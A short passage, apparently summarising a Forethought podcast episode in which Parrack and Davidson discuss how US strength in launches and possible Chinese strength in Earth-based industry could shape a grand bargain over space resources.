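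A new agreement would need the support of the countries most able to take resources without one. The United States leads in launches, but China might pull ahead in industry on Earth, so each could have something the other wanted. In the Forethought episode, Parrack and Davidson discuss how this could shape a grand bargain between the two countries, even if a race into space never happens.
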